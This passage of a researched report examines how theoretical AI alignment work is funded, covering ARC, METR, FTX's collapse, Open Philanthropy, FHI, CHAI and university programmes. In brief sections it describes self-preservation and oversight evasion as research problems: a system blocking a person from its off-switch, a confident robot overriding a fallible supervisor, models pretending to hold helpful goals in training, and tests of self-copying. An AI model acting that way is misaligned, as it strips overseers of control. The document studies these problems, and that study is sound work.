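Most of ARC's known donors also support other theorists. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two general support grants, one of $265,000 in March 2022 and one of $1.25 million over two years, which Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) dates to November 2022. Together they equal about a tenth of the general support Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. Jaan Tallinn gave about $2.2 million. Cause IQ, a directory of American charities, also lists $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs donate, and $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects.

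The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's business, had also given ARC $1.25 million. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, ARC promised to return the money because it believed the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. ARC could afford this, since Give Freely puts its total assets in 2022 at $4.7 million. Open Philanthropy's second grant, also made in November 2022, was for the same amount. This may be a coincidence, but the grant replaced the lost money in full over two years and left ARC more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

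The effect of the return is easiest to see with three donors. Before it, Tallinn had supplied 44 per cent of the money from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and FTX, and the effective number of funders was

N = 1 / (0.44² + 0.31² + 0.25²) ≈ 2.8.

Without FTX, Tallinn's share rises to 59 per cent and N falls to 1.9. Adding Founders Pledge and Effective Ventures lowers the largest funder's share to 31 per cent and raises N to 3.9.

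The record is too incomplete for any of these figures to be reliable. ARC took in about $4.5 million in 2022 and $10 million in 2023. Even if the four remaining donors made all their gifts in those two years, they account for only $7.1 million of the $14.5 million. N was about 2 if Tallinn gave all the rest, and about 16 if the rest came from many small donors. Founders Pledge and Effective Ventures also pass on other people's money, so the gifts from each may have come from one large donor or from dozens.

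### METR and the missing $3.7 million

Much of this money was not for theory. ARC had a second team, under Beth Barnes, that tested what AI systems could do on their own, including whether they could copy themselves or acquire resources. The team separated from ARC in 2023 and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The evaluators had been a large part of ARC. Lucido Data's *Alignment Research Center* lists two theorists, Hilton and Xu, at about $299,000 and $225,000, and two evaluators, Barnes and Hjalmar Wijk, at about $225,000 and $194,000, among the five highest-paid employees for 2023. Christiano took no salary.

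According to Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC's total assets fell by half in 2024, to $3.7 million. The separation, rather than overspending, probably explains the fall. ARC made a single grant of about $4.5 million that year, without which its assets would have grown by roughly $0.8 million.

METR probably received the money, though this is an inference. Grantmaking is not ARC's main work, and money that donors had given for evaluations would naturally follow the evaluators. Kindora gives the exact sum as $4,553,935 and lists it under 2025, but the fall in assets fits 2024 better.

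METR soon grew larger than ARC's finances would have allowed its theory group to become. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists METR's 2024 revenue as $13.6 million and its spending as $8.2 million. If that revenue includes ARC's grant, the grant made up a third of it, and METR raised about $9.1 million elsewhere.

The two teams were working on versions of the same question, what a model will do. The evaluators ran the model, so they could report within weeks whether it had completed a task. Companies can use that result to decide whether to release a model, and officials can use it to draft rules. Donors who disagree about how to solve alignment can still agree that it is useful to know what current systems can do. Fewer donors will support the theorists, because that requires believing that evaluations will eventually miss something important, that mathematics can find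 it, and that this particular mathematics will be ready in time.

The evaluators' tests can miss very rare failures, so their work was not necessarily more valuable than the theorists'. But the theorists will not have a product that a company or a regulator can use until their methods work on trained networks.

### Christiano's absence and return

Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARC's evaluators had left a few months earlier. ARC had already paused hiring for its theory team in January, so Christiano's departure was not the original reason for the pause.

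The research continued after Christiano left. Neyman, who had first worked at ARC as an intern in 2022, wrote in 2025 that it was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than he had ever seen it do. He was recruiting at the time, but the May 2026 paper supports his claim. Christiano was one of that paper's two senior authors, so he had not lost touch with the work. At MIRI, two leaders who had lost confidence in agent foundations stayed and closed the team. At ARC, the people who remained still believed in the programme, and that seems to have mattered more than Christiano's absence.

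Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, with Hilton as vice-president of research, but still spends one day a week at the government centre. ARC is small, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that only one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject. Christiano expects ARC to grow quickly and is looking for a chief of staff and an engineer to automate as much of the research as possible.

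ARC was on SFF's list in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2026 paper's acknowledgements list the British government's Alignment Project, whose partners, according to UK AISI, include OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute. ARC therefore has at least one funder outside the small group of philanthropists who paid for its early years, although neither the size of the award nor ARC's total income for 2026 is public.

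Christiano thinks the rest of the field undervalues this kind of work. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the best single backup. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

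These are his guesses about his own organisation, and a donor has no way to check them. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, a prediction that is easier to check. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of 2022 would have been long enough to cover that period.

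## The FTX collapse and the changing priorities of Open Philanthropy

ARC could afford to return its $1.25 million from FTX because it had other donors. Most of the FTX Future Fund's grants were much smaller, and many recipients had no other funding when the fund collapsed in November 2022. The collapse also left Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor to AI safety, so theorists depended more on what its staff thought was worth funding.

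### The Future Fund in 2022

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) names three other major contributors, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three worked for his companies, so all four donors were tied to the same business.

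By mid-June 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. When a regrantor recommended a grant, the staff checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually replied within 72 hours. The fund also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and its staff chose some grants themselves.

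| | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Open call | 69 grants, about $26 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Staff | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, about $4 million |
| Total | 262 grants, $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million |

The staff's AI figures are the total minus the other two rows. If they are right, the staff gave away more than half the money but made only one AI grant, and nearly all the AI grants began with a regrantor or an applicant.

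Regranting might have suited theorists, because one person who understood a proof could get its author paid within days. But the staff thought they would happily have made about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, without a regrantor's recommendation, so the regrantors' opinions were decisive for only about $6 million. More than half of the regrantors had not yet recommended a grant.

The largest known theory grant, made through the open call, gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. It took up almost a third of the open call's AI money. The staff liked the open call least of their methods. They thought their other activities achieved more than twice as much for the time spent, and they had no plans to repeat the open call soon. Even if FTX had survived, another theorist might have had to wait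 a while for the same chance.

Totals for FTX's support of AI research can be misleading. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, *The New York Times* counted more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. The article puts the Future Fund's money for AI safety at $30 million. Levine's grant and ARC's together make up about 9 per cent of this, and some of the smaller grants may also have paid for theory.

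### Unpaid grants and money that might have to go back

On 10 November 2022 the FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned. In an open letter reported by Fortune (2022), they apologised that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Researchers who had already received their money worried instead that they might have to return it. American bankruptcy law lets the people in charge of a failed company's remaining assets, known as the estate, recover some payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy. These can include gifts made when the company was already insolvent, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

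Receiving a grant that the FTX estate might reclaim could be worse than never getting one. Suppose a theorist received $120,000 for a year's work and had spent $60,000 by November. If the estate asked for the whole sum, the theorist would have to return the unspent $60,000 and find another $60,000 to replace what was spent. A careful person would stop spending at once, which would stop the research even if the estate never asked for the money.

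ABI puts the fund's support for university-linked projects at more than $13 million. It describes some academics who were still waiting for their money and others who were trying to return it before anyone ordered them to. One doctoral student had to drop out, according to another summary of the Reuters report, preserved on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people the fund had left unpaid and, according to its description of the call, from people who wanted to set FTX money aside for FTX's creditors. It did not promise to replace anyone's funding. Through this call, it gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalize to inputs that differ from their training examples. That is about $117,000 a year, or roughly one researcher's salary. Open Philanthropy also spent $753,162 on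 helping individual grantees change careers.

Levine also received money from Open Philanthropy, which granted Cornell $342,645 for his alignment research. This was less than a quarter of what FTX had promised, though Open Philanthropy does not describe the grant as a replacement.

### A higher bar

In the same month, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to longtermist causes, its term for work to protect humanity's long-run future, including work on AI risk. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. Shares in Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen, and more people were looking for grants.

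In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, published *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, which explains how the organisation set a new standard for longtermist grants. Team leaders ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the past 18 months, along with some by FTX's funds. Karnofsky merged their lists and divided the result into tiers. Open Philanthropy would now fund anything at least as good as a tier 4 grant, and would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions. About 40 per cent of its own spending in those 18 months had gone to tier 4 or better, and 70 per cent to tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 per cent of that spending would have met the new standard.

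The budget came from asking how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year without running out too soon. If a fortune earns a return r each year and has to last T years, one can spend a constant fraction of the original sum,

s = r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ).

A donor who earns 5 per cent a year after inflation can spend 8 per cent of the original fortune each year for 20 years, or 5.5 per cent for 50, before the money runs out. With $10 billion, the donor could spend $800 million a year for 20 years. If the fortune is in shares that lose half their value, that falls to $400 million a year, even though the research has not changed.

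Open Philanthropy was not yet spending at this limit and expected its longtermist giving to stay level or rise. The higher bar meant more applicants were competing for the money.

Open Philanthropy would fund a tier 5 grant only if investigating it did not take too much time, which was probably hard on theorists. Daniel Dewey had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda in 2016 and still had doubts. An experimental project of the same quality, which an ordinary machine learning researcher could assess in an afternoon, would have had a better chance. But the staff sometimes ranked the first million dollars of a grant well above the next, which should have helped very small groups.

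Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can check how grants for theoretical work fared, because Karnofsky published the percentages but not the list of grants. Some readers asked for the list so that other donors could fill the gaps. One of them, who helped start charities, said not knowing the standard made people hesitate to found new groups. Another reader replied that people would mistake a judgment about one grant for a judgment about a whole organisation. Both were probably right, but founders still had to guess what the standard was. Karnofsky expected more groups than usual to lose their funding, but he also expected them to have time to plan.

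The smaller funds could not make up the difference, and in 2023 LTFF was itself appealing for donations.

### Good Ventures narrows its interests

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, decided to stop funding several smaller causes, which accounted for less than 5 per cent of its annual giving. It also stopped expanding into new ones. Open Philanthropy apologised to the groups affected and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was "a structural risk".

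It did not publish a list of the causes, but a commenter listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). None of these is alignment theory, and there is no good evidence that a theory group lost a grant because of the decision. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again.

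In the discussion under the announcement, Moskovitz explained that almost every cause he supported took some of his energy as well as his money, and that he found it harder to spend that energy when he lacked conviction. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore set a higher bar for any recommendation that would take up much of the couple's limited attention. Theoretical alignment research is less likely than insect welfare to embarrass a donor, but it may be just as hard to support for a donor who wants to feel convinced.

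Commenters also discussed how the field had come to rely on one couple. One of the people behind Lightspeed Grants, the programme related to SFF, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged attempts to bring in other donors. The programme was meant to let people besides Jaan Tallinn give through the same process, but work on it had stopped, partly because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for the organisers. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a programme that gave away his money, and doubted that a programme financed by Open Philanthropy would have been independent of it.

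Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility. He wrote that when FTX arrived, it had felt as though the field was at last getting several large donors, and that he started worrying about the problem again as soon as FTX was gone. For about nine months in 2022, having a second large donor had made the search for a third seem less urgent.

### What the technical grants paid for

By 2023 Open Philanthropy was giving away more than $750 million a year across all its causes, nearly twice as much as two years before. Little of this paid for technical alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 at around $12 million. Transformer, an AI news publication, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, but that gives it no obvious reason to understate the figure. The *AI safety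 funder bulletin*'s estimate of $400 million for 2025 covers AI safety in general, including policy and training, so comparing it with the $12 million would greatly exaggerate how fast the technical work grew.

Transformer did not separate theory from experiments, and the amount that went to theory would depend on which grants are counted. A narrow rule would count only grants whose stated purpose is mathematical or theoretical. In Open Philanthropy's grants database, this includes a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory. It excludes the money for Levine, which was described only as supporting alignment and safety, and ARC's grants, which were for general support. A broader rule would add all support for groups that work mainly on theory. For 2022 this includes ARC's two grants, but ARC still had its evaluations team then,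 so some of that money probably paid for tests of existing models.

### Twenty-one research areas

A list that Open Philanthropy published in early 2025 is a better guide to its preferences. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research over five months, more than three times Transformer's figure for all of 2024, and had more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks, so a theorist could find out with little effort whether the staff were interested.

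The request named 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight as favourites and three as areas where it would be hard to convince. If an area counts as theory when its main product would be a definition, a theorem or a formal method, two of the 21 qualify, and two more leave room for such work:

| Area | Place for theory | Open Philanthropy's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Main subject | A favourite, especially for people with a strong background in theory |
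| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Main subject | Ordinary |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Includes research on the nature of agency | High bar |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Open to entirely new approaches | High bar |

The other 17 are mostly experimental, such as searching for inputs that make a language model misbehave.

Wu and Hilton studied rare misbehaviour at ARC in 2024. Searching beat extrapolation in their tests, but Open Philanthropy (2025) was more interested in extrapolation, because some failures may be too rare, or depend on conditions too complicated, for any search to find. It preferred tests on events just common enough to measure by brute-force sampling, so that researchers could check their estimates against the results. This favoured ARC's kind of theory over most others, because an outsider can score its estimates.

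A training method's inductive biases are its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the training examples equally well. They matter for alignment because an AI system that has the goal of helping and one that only pretends to have it could behave identically in training. Open Philanthropy hoped that theory could show how likely training is to produce the second kind.

Open Philanthropy also asked anyone explaining why neural networks learn so well to take account of the no free lunch theorem. Suppose a program has to label inputs as safe or unsafe, and has seen the right label for every input but one. If all possible labellings are equally likely, the last input is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so no learning method can do better than tossing a coin. A theory of why networks succeed therefore has to assume something about the world that produces their data. Open Philanthropy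 wanted assumptions that hold in realistic cases, and wanted researchers to check their claims regularly, first on toy models and then on real language models.

Open Philanthropy was least encouraging about agent foundations. It said it might support research on agency, including how to recognise an agent and which kinds of superintelligent mind would stay stable when they reflect on themselves. The second question is close to Demski's work on tiling. But Open Philanthropy said that progress had been extremely difficult and disconnected from real AI systems, and that the subject had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It also feared that its staff lacked the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones, and it advised anyone who had another project to propose that one instead.

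It attached almost the same warning to designing more transparent neural networks, which is largely engineering, so the warning did not reflect a prejudice against mathematics. It also admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. Favouring familiar areas is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, and it would do little harm if there were many donors, because each would know different things. But when one donor dominates, the areas its staff don't know are neglected across the field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made up for the same lack of knowledge by hiring reviewers, and it could have done so again, though the reviews of MIRI had been slow and had not settled much.

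If Open Philanthropy had divided $40 million equally among the 21 areas, each would have received $1.9 million. The two theoretical areas would together have received $3.8 million, about twice what SFF recommended for theorists that year. The actual division may have been very different, since the staff favoured some areas and chose among the proposals they received.

### FAR.AI and its five funders

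FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, does mainly experimental research. It tests whether AI systems hold up against people who try to make them fail, and it also runs workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. In 2025 it secured over $30 million in commitments, about fifteen times SFF's recommendations for theorists in the same year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters:

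- Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called
- Schmidt Sciences
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University
- the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports

FAR.AI did not publish the individual amounts. If the five gave equally and nobody else gave anything, its effective number of funders was 5. If one gave 70 per cent and the others split the rest equally, it was just under 2. CSET began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, so two of the five are not fully independent of each other. Still, if FAR.AI lost any one of them, it could ask the other four for help, whereas Resolution has only one funder.

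Part of the explanation is that people can check FAR.AI's results. Its researchers showed that even AI systems with superhuman skill can have critical weaknesses, which others can test once someone finds them. FAR.AI also appeals to donors who care mostly about policy or about training newcomers. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, train at least 20 fellows a year, hold three large workshops instead of two, and start a team on the technical side of regulation. Researchers at CORAL and AFFINE have much less to offer donors who don't already care about their theorems.

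FAR.AI's $30 million overstates the gap in research funding, because part of it will pay for events, fellowships and policy. But those activities also make the organisation less fragile, which would benefit any theorists it hired.

### Coefficient Giving and the donors still to come

After Good Ventures narrowed its interests in 2024, Open Philanthropy sped up its plans to advise other donors, and in November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It now describes itself as a partner of "leading donors" and offers them funds including Navigating Transformative AI, according to a copy of its home page in Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)*. The wiki's own summary puts the organisation's 2025 giving at over $1 billion across all causes.

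Having more donors would protect theorists if Moskovitz and Tuna lost money or interest, but it would do less for a theorist whose work Coefficient Giving's staff do not understand. If two donors each put $5 million into the same fund, the effective number of funders is 2, but the same few people still decide who gets the $10 million.

Those people committed much more money to theory in 2026, or at least to one group. The $160 million for Resolution is four times the expected budget of the 2025 request. The unconditional part alone is nine times what Transformer counted for all technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Resolution will also run experiments, so not all of the money is for theory. Its research is much closer to the study of inductive biases, which the 2025 request had welcomed, than to agent foundations.

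Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is another possible source of money for theorists. In 2022 it received $15 million from the Future Fund to grant at its own discretion. In 2025 it directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects and expected to direct more in 2026. The AI priorities it mentions are campaigning for better policy in the United States, digital sentience, and building safety mechanisms into computer chips. Its public fund spent $1.5 million from 2,171 donors on six grants for policy, tests of AI systems and research on AI's effects on society, none of which was described as theory. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, so it may have supported theorists without outsiders knowing.

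Employees of AI companies, many of whom have become rich from their shares, could be the largest new source of funding. Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add 1,000 times as much to American philanthropy each year as the whole budget Open Philanthropy expected for its 2025 request. So far there is no clear sign that theorists have received any of this money. Moskovitz, who gave to MIRI in 2026, is an investor in Anthropic rather than an employee, and his gift is not known to be for theory.

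Some of these employees could judge a theorem better than most philanthropists, because they work on the systems it is supposed to describe. But they have full-time jobs, so many will probably give through an advisor such as Coefficient Giving or Longview, or through a shared process such as Lightcone Commons. The share of this money that goes to theorists will then depend largely on whom those advisors ask about the mathematics.

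## Universities and American public science funding

A tenured professor can work on an unpopular theorem without convincing Coefficient Giving's staff or SFF's recommenders that it matters. When FTX collapsed, the mathematician Lionel Levine stood to lose a research grant but kept his job at Cornell. Universities could make theorists much less dependent on a few donors, but so far they have mostly relied on outside funders to pay for research teams, often the same donors who paid for MIRI and ARC.

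### Buying a philosopher's time

The philosopher Steve Petersen teaches at a university and has a theory of abstraction, a subject that John Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat also work on. A friend asked donors for $12,000 a semester for a course buy-out, in which outside money pays the university to release someone from teaching a course, so that Petersen would have more time to work on alignment.

At $24,000 a year each, donors could free part of the time of five such people for the $120,000 that would pay one independent researcher. But if a course takes ten hours a week for 15 weeks, the buy-out costs $80 an hour, compared with about $63 for an independent researcher who works 1,900 hours a year. Still, the university continues to pay Petersen's salary and benefits, so he would still have a job if a donor lost interest after one semester.

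The sum may be too small for the largest funders. Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about 150 times as large, and a small grant in an unfamiliar subject can take as long to assess as a big one. LTFF makes smaller grants, so it is a more natural place to apply.

### Papers, posts and students

Most theorists lack a permanent post and need publications to get one. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers have a few weeks to judge several papers of about ten pages each. *Logical Induction*, by contrast, is more than a hundred pages long. A theorist writing about how an AI could trust a smarter successor also has to explain why the problem matters before presenting a theorem, and a reviewer who isn't persuaded can reject the paper without finding a mistake. The theorist could try a philosophy journal instead, but a computer science department may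 give little weight to a publication there.

Hiring committees cause similar trouble. Sandberg (2024), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for most of its history, describes its hiring in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Early appointment panels included members of the wider faculty, so the institute had to favour candidates whose work outsiders could understand. Later it found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy, and it had great difficulty hiring anyone without a conventional academic career.

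Students take the greatest risk. An American doctorate often lasts five years or more, so a student who joins in the third year of a five-year grant will need other money to finish. After graduating, the student has to impress a hiring committee in an established field, so a responsible supervisor may well suggest adding a few experiments that a machine learning conference would accept. This is good career advice, but if every supervisor gives it, fewer people learn to do the theory.

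### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. It worked on ethics, pandemics and AI policy as well as alignment theory. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Dewey later assessed MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy.

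One problem Armstrong worked on was how to build a machine that is indifferent to being switched off. A system that expects 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if someone stops it has an incentive to keep that person from reaching the switch. Armstrong's solution, utility indifference, is to give the system 10 points for being switched off too, so that it loses nothing. In a later paper with Soares and others at MIRI, he pointed out a weakness in this approach, which is that the system also has no incentive to keep the switch working.

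James Martin, a technology writer, paid for FHI's launch through the Oxford Martin School, which he also financed. Sandberg reports that 60 per cent of FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. On those figures, its effective number of funders was between 2.3 and 2.5, depending on the number of private donors.

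The breakdown leaves out public grants, which paid for some of the work but also influenced what was studied. FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement. The researchers produced what they had promised and tried to keep some time for the questions that interested them more. Sandberg quotes an old complaint that, without unrestricted gifts, the institute had to seek academic grants and do less relevant research, which private donors might then treat as a reason not to give.

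Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made fundraising easier for FHI. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for research on decisions under extreme uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, the Open Philanthropy grants were more than three times the roughly £4 million FHI had received from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors in its first decade. The institute grew to around 40 staff.

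FHI was then unable to spend a large part of the £13.3 million, because the philosophy faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and in 2020 froze both hiring and fundraising. One administrator counted 308 emails needed to get a single small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work.

FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Many junior researchers also left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

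Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased, and it contains little of the faculty's side. He admits that FHI neglected university politics and several times badly misjudged how colleagues would take its messages. A faculty might also have good reasons not to let one donor's grants reshape it. Whoever was more to blame, FHI's reserves could not by themselves keep it running, because the faculty controlled whether it could use them to hire anyone.

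A donor-funded institute inside a university needs two parties to keep supporting it. Suppose that each year there is a 90 per cent chance that the donors continue and, independently, a 90 per cent chance that the university does. The chance that the institute survives five years is

(0.9 × 0.9)⁵ ≈ 35 per cent,

compared with 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, if it needed only the donors. Finding more donors would not have solved FHI's problem. MIRI's theorists were in a similar position two months later, when their own leaders closed the team despite having money to keep it.

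### Berkeley's centre and the off-switch game

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Open Philanthropy provided $5,555,550 over five years. It wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that it knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial amount soon, and that it understood Russell would not announce a centre without a substantial funder.

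Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from Britain's Leverhulme Trust. If only half of the Leverhulme money is counted, to match the five years of Open Philanthropy's grant, Open Philanthropy provided 80 per cent of the funding and the effective number of funders was 1.5. Even these figures overstate the centre's independence, because Russell had already committed most of the older money or soon would. He thought CHAI could eventually use $7 million a year, more than six times the grant's annual amount.

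Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that, after two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. It was willing to fund a university centre for five years on even odds of this modest success, at about the same time as it offered MIRI one year of funding.

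Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a five-year renewal of $11,955,246 in January 2021. Good Ventures also lists $200,000 in 2019 for students and postdoctoral researchers. Other money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that had also supported MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave the charity $705,000 to work with CHAI, partly so that it could employ machine learning researchers itself, and another $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing, as Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes. Hiring through a charity may have spared CHAI some of the delays that FHI suffered. Together with the original grant, these four grants come to $18.9 million, and Open Philanthropy made others.

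CHAI's researchers took a different approach to Armstrong's problem. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed, a robot is unsure whether an action would help the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0, and

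E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The robot never does worse by leaving the person in control. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is harmful.

Unlike Armstrong's system, this robot has an incentive to keep the switch working, as long as it is uncertain and trusts the person's judgment. If the person errs a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 40 per cent. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will wait only for someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. A very confident robot may therefore ignore an ordinary, fallible supervisor,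 even though its confidence might be mistaken.

CHAI planned to study other conceptual questions, such as the properties of an ideal system of values and whether values stay stable over time. But much of its work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. A student who writes about robots that infer what people want can therefore apply for jobs with experience in a recognised subject.

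### Game theory at Carnegie Mellon

Research at Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University is closer to agent foundations. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) describes "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", in which AI systems that each pursue their own aims produce a result that is bad for all of them. He wants to know whether AI systems could avoid these tragedies by using abilities that people lack.

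One such ability is showing another agent your source code. Suppose two owners each submit a program that can cooperate or defect. If both programs cooperate, each scores 3; if both defect, each scores 1; and if only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In ordinary game theory, each program should defect, since that scores higher whatever the other does. But suppose both owners submit this program: "Read the other program. If it is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." Both programs then cooperate and score 3. An owner who submitted anything else would face a defector and score at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

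This idea is older than the lab, and it is fragile: one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. Conitzer and colleagues published a study at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, of agents that can see only roughly how similar they are. Reasoning about one's own copies is a standard topic in agent foundations, but it seems to have been easier to publish as game theory by an established computer scientist.

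All $3.5 million of FOCAL's funding appears to trace back to one donor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* lists $500,000 from the foundation itself, which its grants page dates to 2021 to 2025, and $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The same nonprofit had given the foundation its initial $15 million. It has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. It is not one of the main funders of MIRI and ARC.

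The foundation has also made smaller grants to professors elsewhere. It gave Joseph Halpern at Cornell $123,682 to work on a definition of intention, including a group's shared intention, and Ariel Procaccia at Harvard $233,264 to study how an AI system could serve many people whose preferences conflict. Later it announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on interacting AI systems, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and a British government agency as partners.

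Separating the universities' own contributions from the donors' gives this picture:

| | What the university normally provides | Outside money for research |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen | Salary | $12,000 a semester, requested |
| FHI | A home in the philosophy faculty | The Martin School and Amlin, later mainly Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI | Professors' salaries | At least $18.9 million from Open Philanthropy |
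| FOCAL | Conitzer's salary | $3.5 million, apparently from one donor |

If the donors left, Russell and Conitzer would still be professors and could continue to publish theory, but their students and postdoctoral researchers would have to find other funding or change subjects. Their groups depend on donors less than MIRI does, since the person who understands each research programme best would stay.

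### The National Science Foundation

American professors usually apply to the government for money to pay a team. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research outside medicine, opened a programme on AI safety in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. The programme was to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects, with up to $800,000 for each smaller project and $1.5 million for each larger one, according to the NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023).

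Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme. If that was its whole contribution and NSF spent the full $20 million, Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of a government programme. This was an efficient use of its money, because it helped direct about $15 million of public money towards safety for less than it had given to launch CHAI, and NSF's reviewers assessed the proposals.

The rules suited some kinds of theory. NSF wanted precise safety guarantees, accepted mathematical proof as evidence, and listed systems that competently achieve the wrong objective among its concerns. But every applicant had to plan to validate the methods through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual learning systems. NSF would return a proposal for a larger project without review if it lacked an experiment on a real system. Demski's tiling theorems would have had little chance, and he couldn't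 have applied anyway because he was an individual without an institution.

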